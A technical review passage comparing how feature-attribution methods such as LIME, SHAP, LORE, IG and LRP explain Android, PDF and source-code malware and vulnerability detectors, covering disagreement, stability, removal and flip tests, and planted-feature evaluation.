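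**The methods may have explained different classes.** A detector with two outputs gives one score for malware and one for benign apps, and explaining the wrong one reverses every sign. Studies number the classes differently. *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection* (Yu, 2024) labels malware 0 and benign apps 1, the opposite of the more common convention. The five SHAP values add up to −0.0785, which is a little odd for a flagged app, because its attributions should normally have a positive total. But the other 290 features could easily make up the difference. Reversing the signs would also turn getLine1Number into evidence that the app is harmless.

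**The reference values may differ.** LIME gives most weight to altered copies close to the app, while SHAP also uses hybrids that take most of their features from background apps. READ_SMS might raise the score of apps like this one but lower the score of many others, perhaps because harmless messaging apps request it too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an experiment in which changing IG's baseline from zeros to mean values reversed the signs of most features' attributions.

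Sampling noise could also explain the opposite signs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that both KernelSHAP and LIME vary noticeably with the random samples they draw. If noise reversed one of the signs, it was more likely LIME's, because LIME's weight for READ_SMS is less than half its largest weight, while SHAP's value for READ_SMS is more than twice its next largest.

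*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ruling out such causes before concluding that two methods disagree in substance. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then repeats the calculation with more samples. The explanations of the example app have not gone through these checks, so their conflict can't show that either LIME or SHAP is wrong.

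### Little overlap across ten datasets

The app comes from a study by Fan and colleagues, who used five malware collections of 1,260 to 9,133 apps each, dating from 2010 to 2018. They combined each collection with 10,000 Google Play apps that no scanner on VirusTotal had flagged, and trained detectors on about half of the apps. They also trained classifiers that sort malware into families, which gave ten datasets in all.

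Each app had 295 yes/no features: 259 function calls, 33 permissions and three intents, which are messages that request or announce an action. The features came from FeatureSmith, a system that collects features from scientific papers about malware. Almost all of them have therefore appeared in a paper about malicious behaviour, which makes it difficult to judge an explanation by how plausible it looks.

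The main detectors were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They were accurate, with F-measures between 0.96 and 0.98. (The F-measure is high only if a detector misses little malware and raises few false alarms.)

To compare two explanations, Fan and colleagues calculated the overlap between their sets of top features, $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

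For the example app, LORE and SHAP share only getLine1Number. LORE gives four features and SHAP gives five, so the overlap is 2/9, or 0.22. The average overlap for this app across all ten pairs of methods is about 0.14. Even this overstates the agreement, because the formula ignores signs and counts READ_SMS as shared by LIME and SHAP, which give it opposite signs.

The average overlap stayed below 0.3 on all ten datasets, whether the researchers compared only the top feature or as many as the top 20. That is low for explanations of the same verdict by the same detector, though far above the overlap of about 0.02 expected by chance between two random sets of five out of 295 features.

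The overlap is low partly because LORE's rules for malware detection contained only about three features on average. If LIME lists 20 features and all three of LORE's are among them, the overlap is still only 6/23, or 0.26. Short rules lower the overlap less when each method lists five features, but it was low there too. The average of 0.3 covers all ten pairs of methods, so the overlap between LIME and SHAP may be higher or lower.

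### Stability across similar detectors

Since nobody knew the correct explanation for each app, Fan and colleagues compared the methods on three indirect measures: stability, robustness and effectiveness.

The stability test measured how much the explanations of the same app overlapped across random forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85, Anchor and LORE below 0.6, and LEMNA averaged less than 0.4. The results were similar for four forests with 100 trees each and different random seeds.

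For one app, LORE's rule required sendTextMessage to be absent when the forest had 99 trees and present when it had 100. The app hadn't changed, so at least one of these rules described it incorrectly.

A method's explanations may be highly stable because the detectors use the same features, or because the method misses real differences between them. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found signs that LIME misses such differences between models of about equal accuracy. SHAP's top features differed between two models in 10% to 12% of cases, while LIME's almost never did. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which tends to pick out the same dominant feature for every model.

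SHAP's high stability score also depends on the task, so the 0.85 for small yes/no tables may not hold for other detectors. Warnecke and colleagues found almost no overlap between repeated SHAP explanations of long Android programs, which have far more than 295 features. Even on ordinary tabular data, *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found LIME and SHAP much less robust than DeepLIFT when explaining two neural networks, one for bank customers and one for home-equity loans.

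### Similar explanations within a malware family

Fan and colleagues measured robustness without changing any inputs, although the term usually means that small changes to an input have little effect on its explanation. They assumed that apps in the same malware family should have similar explanations, and subtracted the average overlap between families from the average overlap within them. The table gives the results for one collection with 36 families, using five features per explanation.

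| Method | Overlap within families | Overlap between families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| SHAP | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 |
| Anchor | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 |
| LORE | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 |

Much of LIME's clear lead over SHAP comes from a few large families. SHAP scored only 0.105 on Plankton, which has 448 test apps, and 0.179 on Waps, which has 386. It scored 0.875 on Mobiletx, which has 41. SHAP beat LIME in 11 of the 36 families. If every family counted equally, the gap would halve, with LIME averaging 0.59 and SHAP 0.46.

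The ranking also depends on subtracting the overlap between families from the overlap within them. LIME often gives similar explanations for apps from different families, and its overlap within families is 3.7 times its overlap between them, compared with 4.6 times for SHAP. Judged by this ratio, SHAP distinguishes families better than LIME.

A good explanation also might not score highly. Malware families often hide in copies of unrelated apps, and a classifier may recognise different members of a family by different features. An accurate method would then have to explain those members differently.

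### Why the flip test may favour LIME

Fan and colleagues measured effectiveness by flipping the top features of each explanation, from 1 to 0 or the reverse, and checking whether the classifier's output changed. For malware detection, LIME came first, followed by LORE, then Anchor and SHAP close together, with LEMNA last. For sorting malware into families, SHAP came second behind LIME. LIME also came first with three other types of classifier, and the researchers concluded that it seemed the most suitable method for malware analysis.

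The test resembles LIME, which also relies mainly on copies of the app with only a few features changed. SHAP instead divides the credit for the whole score among the features.

A detector with three features, A, B and C, illustrates the difference. Its score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if an app has A, B or both, and rises by another 0.2 if it has C. It flags apps that score 0.7 or more. An app with all three features scores 0.8.

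| | A | B | C | Score after flipping the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all-zero reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 (still flagged) |
| LIME, only copies with one feature changed | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.6 (no longer flagged) |

Removing A alone doesn't change the score because B is still there, so SHAP fails the test with one flip and LIME passes. But A and B together do account for most of the score, as the SHAP values indicate. Flipping the top two features instead lowers the score to 0.3 with SHAP's ranking and only to 0.6 with LIME's.

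Another problem with the test is that three of the five SHAP values for the example app are negative. If they describe the malware score, the app's entries for these features lower that score, and flipping them should raise it. SHAP would then do worse on the test because it included evidence against the verdict. Flipping only features with positive attributions would avoid this.

LIME's negative weights may even improve its results. If the app doesn't call addView, flipping that feature adds the call, and LIME's negative weight implies that the malware score will fall. According to LIME's explanations, flipping addView helped to change the verdict for more than a third of the malware in two of the five collections.

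The test is also unfair to Anchor. Anchor finds conditions that are enough to produce the detector's verdict, but other features of the app may also be enough. Breaking the conditions therefore may not change the verdict, even if the rule is correct.

Fan and colleagues also compared LIME's top features with what analysts had written about three malware families. For FakeInst, which sends texts to premium numbers, LIME's features included SEND_SMS. For Svpeng, which can lock a phone by covering its screen, they included the permission to draw over other apps. These matches are encouraging, but they can't support LIME's higher ranking because the researchers didn't make the same comparison for SHAP.

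### A later comparison on Android apps

Yu repeated part of this comparison in a master's thesis, with 2,400 malicious and 2,400 benign apps and four types of classifier. LIME again gave the most consistent explanations, this time across different types of classifier, with a consistency rate of 69.94%. To calculate this rate, Yu took every feature that appeared in at least one explanation of an app, found the share of classifiers for which it appeared, and averaged the shares. For example, if the explanations for two classifiers list A, B, C and B, C, D, the rate is 75%.

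Different types of classifier can make the same prediction from different features, so a high rate is not necessarily a good sign. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP explanations of models that make the same predictions.

SHAP scored highest on Yu's other measure, the soundness rate, with 97.41%. This rate measures whether explanations stay the same after the researcher adds irrelevant features to the data. A quarter of the score depends on keeping the new features out of the explanation and three quarters on keeping the old ones in. However, each of the 200 added features had the same value in every app. If the background data comes from these apps, interventional SHAP always gives such features a value of zero, so the test is very easy for SHAP. Features that vary between apps but have no effect on the detector would be a harder test.

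The thesis thus supports the finding that LIME's explanations are consistent, but it did not repeat the flip test for LIME and SHAP.

### How often methods disagree outside malware

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied such conflicts more generally in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. The interviewees paid attention to which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

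The researchers turned these answers into measures of agreement. For the top $k$ features of two explanations:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the $k$ features that both explanations include.
- **Rank agreement** is the share that both include in the same position.
- **Sign agreement** is the share that both include with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.

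For the example app, LIME and SHAP share only READ_SMS, so their feature agreement is 0.2. Their rank agreement is zero. SHAP and LEMNA share two features and both rank READ_SMS first, so their feature agreement is 0.4 and their rank agreement is 0.2. Sign agreement is zero for both pairs because the methods give the shared features opposite signs, a conflict that Fan and colleagues' overlap measure does not detect.

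Two further measures compare how two explanations order the features that the user selects. One is the correlation between the two rankings, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) later used feature agreement and rank agreement to compare explanations of text summaries.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP didn't contribute to these disagreements, because the data had only seven features and KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 coalitions.

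Feature agreement was higher on the same data, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so two random sets of five would have an average agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.

The results for images were very different. LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90 when they explained large regions of an image. Gradient methods explained individual pixels. The rankings from IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001. How much LIME and SHAP disagree therefore depends on the data, the model and what counts as a feature.

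In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant, choosing defendants for whom the two methods' rankings agreed most closely. Even so, participants judged in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations, they picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option. Common reasons were that SHAP suits tabular data or was more familiar to them, but neither reason is evidence that KernelSHAP explained the prediction correctly.

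Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used some measure of how well an explanation fits the model. The paper's figure of 86% for responses that described an arbitrary rule or no solution corresponds to 12 of these 14 people. The group was small and included no malware analysts, but an analyst with the five explanations of the example app would face the same problem.

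### Merging explanations

Some researchers propose combining several explanations instead of choosing one, as in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025), which cites several earlier proposals. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Windows malware.

The detector represents each program as a graph, in which nodes are blocks of instructions and edges are possible steps from one block to another. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges, classified 94.74% of the programs correctly. The explanation methods ranked the edges by importance.

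The researchers' method, RankFusion, merges two such rankings. If the two ranks of an edge are close, it takes the larger one. If they are far apart, it uses the rank from whichever method has performed better so far. To measure performance, the researchers keep only the highest-ranked edges and record the detector's accuracy on this smaller graph.

RankFusion merged IG with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works backwards through a network. Accuracy was higher than with either method alone at every graph size, but the researchers call the gain over IG modest. They used the same accuracy measure to settle the conflicts and to judge the result, so some improvement was to be expected.

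High accuracy is also easy to reach on this data. Malware makes up 2,146 of the 2,656 programs, so a detector that labelled every program malicious would be 81% accurate.

How the smaller graph was built had a much larger effect than merging. Keeping only the top edges often leaves disconnected pieces. Requiring the edges to connect nearly doubled the accuracy for GNNExplainer, one of the other methods, at most graph sizes, even though its ranking of the edges stayed the same. The accuracy measure therefore partly reflects whether the smaller graph resembles the connected graphs that the detector was trained on.

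Guided backpropagation is a questionable method to include in a merged ranking. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, its explanations fail a basic check because they change little when random weights replace the network's trained ones. The merged ranking can inherit this weakness.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues did not include SHAP, and their approach would not resolve the conflict over READ_SMS. The permission ranks fourth of 295 features in LIME's explanation and first in SHAP's, so RankFusion would probably treat the two ranks as close. The merged ranking would have no signs, so the analyst would no longer see that the methods disagreed about the permission's sign. If the signs differ because LIME describes the presence of the permission and SHAP describes its absence, the two explanations are more useful separately.

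### Agreement is not proof

Methods can also agree because they share a weakness. For example, a detector that behaves unusually on altered inputs can mislead both LIME and KernelSHAP. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared them with a formal method that can prove its explanations correct. The average correlation with the formal ranking was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. The formal method ranks all the features in its explanation equally, so even a perfect match would not reach 1, but these values are close to zero.

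Planting features known to decide the verdict tests an explanation method more directly than comparing it with other methods. But even a correct explanation describes only the detector. For a linear detector with an all-zero reference, SHAP and IG always agree exactly because both multiply each feature's weight by its value, and they would still agree if the detector recognised malware only by the year it was collected.

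## Six methods compared on Android and PDF detectors

Warnecke and colleagues tested LIME, LEMNA, KernelSHAP, gradients, IG and LRP on neural networks for security tasks. They ranked SHAP near the bottom and recommended IG and LRP. Fan and colleagues independently worked on a similar comparison at the same time and found SHAP to be one of the most stable methods.

### The detectors and the criteria

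The study used three malware detectors and VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in source code.

| System | Input | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Drebin's yes/no features | 129,013 Android apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | 135 yes/no features of a PDF file | 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files | 99.4% |
| DAMD | An Android app's sequence of instructions | 863 benign and 1,260 malicious apps | 94.9% |
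| VulDeePecker | 50 tokens of C or C++ code | 39,757 snippets, 10,444 of them vulnerable | 90.8% |

Drebin+ and Mimicus+ are small networks with two hidden layers of 200 units each. DAMD is a convolutional network, which detects short patterns anywhere in the sequence, and VulDeePecker is a recurrent network, which processes the tokens in order. The accuracy of Drebin+ overstates its performance because about 96% of the apps are benign. Drebin+ caught 92% of the malware, and about 7% of its alerts were false.

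To check whether the choice of method mattered, the researchers first compared the top ten features from each pair of methods, or the top 50 instructions for DAMD, and found considerable differences. One VulDeePecker example copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. IG highlighted wmemset, which fills the source text. LIME highlighted memmove, which does the copying, and counted wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability. LIME's explanation looks better to a programmer because memmove causes the overflow, but the network may still have relied on wmemset.

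To choose between such explanations, Warnecke and colleagues defined six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy is a removal test. It measures how far the score falls when the top-ranked features are removed.
- Descriptive sparsity measures how many features have attributions close to zero, since an analyst can read only a few.
- Completeness requires a usable explanation for every possible input.
- Stability requires the same top features each time the method explains the same input.
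- Efficiency requires explanations fast enough not to delay an analyst's work.
- Robustness requires that an attacker can't alter an input so that its explanation no longer matches the prediction.

For descriptive accuracy, number the features by rank and let $f_c$ be the detector's score for the class it originally predicted. After removal of the top $k$ features, the score is

$$\text{DA}_k(x)=f_c\bigl(x\mid x_1=0,\dots,x_k=0\bigr)$$

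The researchers plotted this score against $k$ and calculated the area under the curve. If the top features matter, the score falls quickly and the area is small.

### Poor scores for SHAP

The table shows the removal results (lower is better) and the share of top features that repeated runs had in common (higher is better).

| Method | Removal: Drebin+ | Removal: Mimicus+ | Removal: DAMD | Overlap: Drebin+ | Overlap: Mimicus+ | Overlap: DAMD |
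|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.040 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.421 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.257 | 0.411 | 0.007 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IG | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SHAP had the worst removal score on Drebin+ and Mimicus+. LEMNA had the worst on DAMD, where only IG and LRP found instructions with a large effect. On VulDeePecker, LIME (0.571) and IG (0.574) scored about the same, and SHAP again scored worst (0.869).

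An overlap of 0.257 means two SHAP runs on the same app shared two or three of their top ten features. Gradients, IG and LRP always gave the same result because they use no random sampling.

IG was also the sparsest method on all four systems, with scores between 0.84 and 1.00, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for SHAP. For one DAMD app, LRP gave 14 instructions an attribution above a fifth of the maximum, while LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions an attribution that high. But a method that picked ten features at random would also be very sparse, and Warnecke and colleagues stress that an explanation must be both sparse and accurate.

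A software setting can now determine how sparse KernelSHAP's attributions are. According to the SHAP documentation, KernelSHAP has kept only ten features by default since version 0.47. On a detector with 2,381 columns, at least 99.6% of the attributions would be exactly zero. Because the attributions must add up to the difference in score, the ten remaining features also receive the attribution of those left out. An analyst who wants an attribution for every column has to change this setting.

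The researchers gave all six methods the lowest rating for robustness, relying on earlier attacks instead of running their own. Some of these attacks alter an input so that the classifier gets it wrong but the explanation hardly changes, and others change the explanation but not the prediction. The attacks would be harder to carry out on malware, because an attacker can't change a yes/no feature slightly, and changing instructions may break the program.

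### The effect of removing features with zeros

In the removal test, the researchers set features of Drebin+ and Mimicus+ to zero and replaced DAMD's instructions with ones that do nothing. *Back to the Baseline* proved that filling in zeros favours IG on linear models. It also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that their ranking depended on the value that replaced the removed pixels. None of the tested replacements both removed the information and left a realistic image.

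Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with such tests on images. The shape of the removed area can itself give information to the classifier. Something similar could happen with DAMD, because the network may respond to a long run of instructions that do nothing as well as to the loss of the original instructions.

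However, a bias towards zeros can't explain SHAP's low rank. Warnecke and colleagues describe LIME and SHAP as setting random entries to zero, so both use a reference similar to IG's. On a linear detector, exact SHAP values would get the same removal score as IG. SHAP's much worse result must therefore come from how it shares credit in nonlinear detectors, or from errors in estimating the SHAP values.

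A method that shares credit between features doesn't necessarily score poorly. For example, the earlier detector starts at 0.1, adds 0.5 if an app has A, B or both, and adds 0.2 if it has C. SHAP ranks A and B above C, while a method that changes one feature at a time ranks C first.

| Order of removal | Score at the start | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
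| A, B, C (SHAP) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.500 |
| C, A, B (one feature at a time) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

SHAP does worse after one removal but slightly better over the whole curve, which is what the area measures.

Estimation error is a more likely cause on Drebin+. If only a quarter of SHAP's top features appear again in the next run, many of them are probably there by chance, and removing them has little effect. The three sampling methods also rank in the same order for stability and removal on Drebin+. But on Mimicus+, LEMNA was less stable than SHAP and still had a better removal score, so estimation error may not be the whole explanation. Running KernelSHAP on Mimicus+ with more and more coalitions would test this, because SHAP's score of 0.565 should fall towards IG's 0.206 if estimation error is the cause.

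### Explanations that contain only zeros

For one app on Drebin+, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. The paper's text calls the app benign, although a caption labels it as FakeInstaller malware. Gradients attributed the same prediction to the touchscreen, the app's entry in the launcher menu and the permission to use the internet.

Warnecke and colleagues attribute the empty explanation to having too few altered copies with the opposite verdict. Only a few features make an app malicious, so removing features at random often changes the verdict on malware to benign, but rarely makes a benign app look malicious. They found that a usable explanation was sometimes possible when only 5% of the copies changed class. On Drebin+, 97.1% of the malicious apps reached that level but only 31% of the benign apps did. The paper also gives 24.2% and 32.6% for the benign apps, but 31% fits best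 with its statement that 66.3% of all apps fell short.

But KernelSHAP doesn't need any copies to change class if it receives the detector's scores and not just its verdicts. A copy whose malware score rises from 0.02 to 0.10 is still classified as benign, but the 0.08 difference helps to estimate the attributions. The 31% therefore doesn't show how often KernelSHAP fails. It is more useful as a warning to analysts who can see only verdicts, for example when testing a commercial product.

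KernelSHAP can still return only zeros for at least three reasons:

- The analyst may have supplied verdicts, which are the same for all the copies.
- The library's feature selection may have discarded every feature.
- The app may have the same score as the reference, so that there is no difference to explain.

In the third case, zeros can be the correct answer. On the two-permission detector, an app that requests neither permission scores 0.1, the same as the all-zero reference, so both SHAP values are zero. With the earlier malware background, in which every app requests SEND_SMS and half also request READ_PHONE_STATE, the average score is 0.5. Learning that the app lacks either one of the permissions is enough to lower this to 0.1, so they share the drop equally and each gets −0.2. The explanation is now useful because it shows that lacking both permissions gives the app a lower score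 than this malware's average.

An analyst who gets an empty explanation should therefore compare the app's score with the background's average score. If the scores differ, the software or its input is at fault. If they match, a background of malware may give a more informative explanation. This problem affects benign apps far more than malware, so it matters less to an analyst who only explains alerts than to one who wants to know why a detector missed something.

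### How sampling makes SHAP unstable

The two-permission detector also shows that KernelSHAP can produce different attributions for the same app. With the all-zero reference, its regression divides a total of 0.8 between the two permissions, using the two coalitions in which only one permission is known.

Suppose KernelSHAP draws these coalitions at random. If it happens to draw only the one with SEND_SMS, the best fit gives SEND_SMS 0 and READ_PHONE_STATE 0.8. If it draws only the other one, the two values are swapped. If a share $q$ of the draws contain SEND_SMS, the estimate is

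$$\hat\phi_{\text{SMS}}=0.8\,(1-q)$$

The correct value is 0.4, and the standard deviation of the estimate is $0.4/\sqrt n$ for $n$ draws. This is 0.04 with 100 draws and 0.02 with 400. The attributions add up to 0.8 in every run, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. (The real library would include both coalitions in such a small example and get the exact answer.)

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied this error in general and proved that KernelSHAP's estimates approach the correct SHAP values as the number of coalitions grows. When they explained one prediction of a person's income 250 times, almost all of the error was random rather than systematic. Their experiments suggest that the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, as in the example, so halving the typical error takes four times as many coalitions.

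They also proposed drawing each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In the example, every draw of SEND_SMS then comes with a draw of READ_PHONE_STATE, so the estimate is always 0.4. Real detectors don't benefit this much, but pairing also reduced the variance in their experiments.

Covert and Lee also propose stopping KernelSHAP's sampling of coalitions when the largest standard deviation among the attribution estimates is a small fraction, for example 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The *shapr* package (2025) applies a version of this rule to many predictions at once. It estimates the variance by repeatedly resampling the coalitions it has already scored.

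More coalitions would very probably have made SHAP more stable on Mimicus+. For 135 features, the library uses 2,318 coalitions by default. Warnecke and colleagues could calculate a gradient for this network in about eight microseconds per file, so scoring a million coalitions with a single reference should take seconds. If they used the default, a million would be about 430 times as many, and should reduce the typical error to about a twentieth of its size. Adding coalitions is much less practical for DAMD's long programs.

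Even very accurate SHAP values can rank features differently from run to run. The two permissions in the example are exactly tied, so if KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random, which permission ranks first is random too, however many coalitions it uses. Near-ties are likely in Drebin's data. One app in the study had a web address and a page on the same site as separate features, and a network could easily give them similar weights. If the gap between the highest and lowest attributions is 0.4, the 1% rule allows a standard deviation of 0.004, so two features whose attributions differ by less than about 0.01 could swap places between runs.

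Drawing a new background sample for each run adds more variation to the explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that, on their large credit dataset, explanations of very confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones. A malware score of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that the explanation is stable.

### Why the two Android studies disagree about stability

Fan and colleagues reported a stability of about 0.85 for SHAP. The two groups' overlap formulas give the same result when both lists have the same length, so this figure is on the same scale as the 0.257 for Drebin+. But Warnecke and colleagues explained the same file three times with the same network, while Fan and colleagues trained several similar random forests and compared their explanations of the same app.

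This doesn't fully explain the difference. Each forest needed its own SHAP run, so unless all runs used the same random seed, the 0.85 also includes sampling noise. The noise must have been much lower than on Drebin+.

One likely reason is the number of features. Fan and colleagues used 295, for which KernelSHAP draws 2,638 coalitions by default, or about nine per feature. Drebin's full table has hundreds of thousands of columns. But the number of features can't be the only reason, because the overlap for Mimicus+, which has only 135 features, was still 0.411.

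The type of detector probably matters too. A random forest averages the votes of many trees, so its score tends to change in small steps. A neural network's score can jump when a few features change, which makes it harder to fit with a linear regression. Fan and colleagues found LIME and SHAP much less stable on neural networks than on support vector machines, although both still did well compared with the other methods. The number of coalitions may also have differed, but Warnecke and colleagues don't report theirs.

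The forests were also very similar to one another, and their ten most informative features were nearly the same. Warnecke and colleagues ran a comparable test on models that differed more. They trained new networks with one, two or three hidden layers to imitate Drebin+ and Mimicus+, and explained the originals and the imitations with LRP. The top ten features overlapped by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+. LRP has no sampling noise, so these differences came from the networks.

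Hwang and colleagues measured both kinds of variation on the same data. They trained a model with different random seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed, then kept one model and varied the background sample. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while rerunning SHAP caused more on two with about 45,000 rows. A malware analyst would need both tests, because a high score on one doesn't imply a high score on the other.

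The two Android studies also rank the three methods they share differently:

| | Warnecke and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | LIME 0.353, LEMNA 0.289, SHAP 0.279 | LIME and SHAP about 0.85, LEMNA below 0.4 |
| Effect of the top features, best first | LIME, LEMNA, SHAP | LIME, SHAP, LEMNA |

The first column averages the results for all four systems. Fan and colleagues write that only their study measures effectiveness, but their flip test measures much the same thing as descriptive accuracy.

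Both studies rank LIME first, but both tests resemble LIME's own procedure, so the agreement is weaker support for LIME than two independent results would be. LEMNA's rank may depend on its settings and on the type of detector. LEMNA had low stability in both studies, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the random starting values of the algorithm that fits its mixture of linear models.

### Different answers without an error

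Noise and mistakes are not the only reasons for disagreement. On the smooth version of the two-permission detector, $0.1+0.8\,x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is SEND_SMS and $x_2$ is READ_PHONE_STATE, IG from an all-zero baseline gives each permission 0.4, as SHAP does. When both inputs are at $\alpha$, the gradient for SEND_SMS is $0.8\alpha$, so

$$\text{IG}_{\text{SMS}}=\int_0^1 0.8\,\alpha\,d\alpha=0.4$$

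Gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, gives 0.8 for each permission, and so does removing one permission at a time.

All of these numbers are correct, but an analyst needs the 0.8 to see how to change the verdict and the 0.4 to get shares that add up.

Gradient methods also depend on how the detector scores inputs that can't exist. Suppose another network computes $0.1+0.8\,x_1^2x_2$. Since 0 and 1 don't change when squared, it gives every possible app the same score as the first network. Yet the explanations differ:

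| Method | First network: SEND_SMS, READ_PHONE_STATE | Second network: SEND_SMS, READ_PHONE_STATE |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all-zero reference | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| IG, all-zero baseline | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.53, 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80, 0.80 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Removing one feature | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 |

IG correctly reflects the second network's stronger response to fractional values of SEND_SMS, but these values never occur in real apps, which either request a permission or don't. SHAP evaluates the detectors here only on combinations of zeros and ones, so it gives the same explanation for detectors whose outputs match on every app. None of the six criteria measures this advantage of SHAP on yes/no features.

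### How far the recommendation of IG and LRP goes

Warnecke and colleagues recommend IG and LRP for explaining neural networks in security. They suggest that analysts without access to the network's weights use LIME, or train an imitation of the network and apply a white-box method to it. They write that white-box methods rank higher on all the criteria, but LIME's removal score, averaged over the four systems, is slightly better than that of plain gradients (0.582 versus 0.600).

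The white-box methods are perfectly stable, but a repeatable explanation can still be wrong. Fan and colleagues give the example of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using the classifier. It would return the same result every time and explain nothing about the prediction. Recommended methods can also fail. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), IG, LRP and plain gradients did about as badly as random rankings in a removal test on a network with known logic. LRP and gradients credited only the last symbol of the input, regardless of which symbols had decided the result.

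A later comparison, *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023), supports the general ranking. It tested nine methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and IG and DeepLIFT were better than LIME and SHAP at finding relevant features. But the methods often disagreed, and security experts found the explanations hard to use. The researchers also warn that a method can do well on numerical tests and still give high importance to irrelevant features. *XAI and Android Malware Models* (2024) found no accepted standard for choosing or evaluating explanation methods for malware.

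The case for IG and LRP is strongest for a neural network with many inputs, where KernelSHAP would need more coalitions than it is practical to evaluate. The study does not show whether a longer SHAP run would do as well with 135 features. For a LightGBM detector, the comparison gives no reason to avoid SHAP, because IG and LRP can't explain it and TreeSHAP gives the same explanation in every run with the same background data.

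## Testing explanations where the deciding features are known

Warnecke and colleagues' removal test ranks IG above SHAP, while Fan and colleagues' flip test ranks LIME first. Neither test includes a known correct explanation, so neither can show which method found the features that the detector used. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that detects vulnerabilities in source code. The network classified one code snippet as vulnerable with complete confidence. Removing the fifth of the words that gradients ranked highest lowered the score by about 72 percentage points, and so did removing the fifth that IG ranked highest, although the two methods had picked very different words. Removing a random fifth lowered the score more, by 88 points.

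He and colleagues think this happens because the altered inputs no longer resemble the training data. On one image dataset, an outlier detector flagged 10% of the original test images and 64% of those with features removed. Random removal also did well on the Android and source-code detectors, though the problem was milder than on images.

Experts can't establish which explanation is correct just by judging which looks right either, because a detector can classify a file correctly using features that no analyst would consider. Some researchers therefore build test cases in which they know which features the detector uses.

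### Making one feature decide the label

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, change the training data so that an accurate model has to use a planted feature. Applied to a table of malware features, their procedure would have three steps:

1. Give every file a random label, so that its existing features no longer predict the label.
2. Add a marker column that is 1 for the files now labelled malicious and 0 for the others.
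3. Train a detector on this table and measure its accuracy on new rows made in the same way.

Without the marker, any detector would be right about half the time. A detector that is right 95% of the time must be using the marker, so a correct explanation should attribute its predictions almost entirely to the marker.

The random labels are essential. In an earlier test, other researchers used photos in which the background always matched the animal, and they assumed that the model used only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these photos could recognise the background alone or the animal alone, so that assumption was wrong.

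To score an explanation, they calculate the planted features' share of all the credit, ignoring signs. If $F$ is the set of planted features and $s_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, the share is

$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

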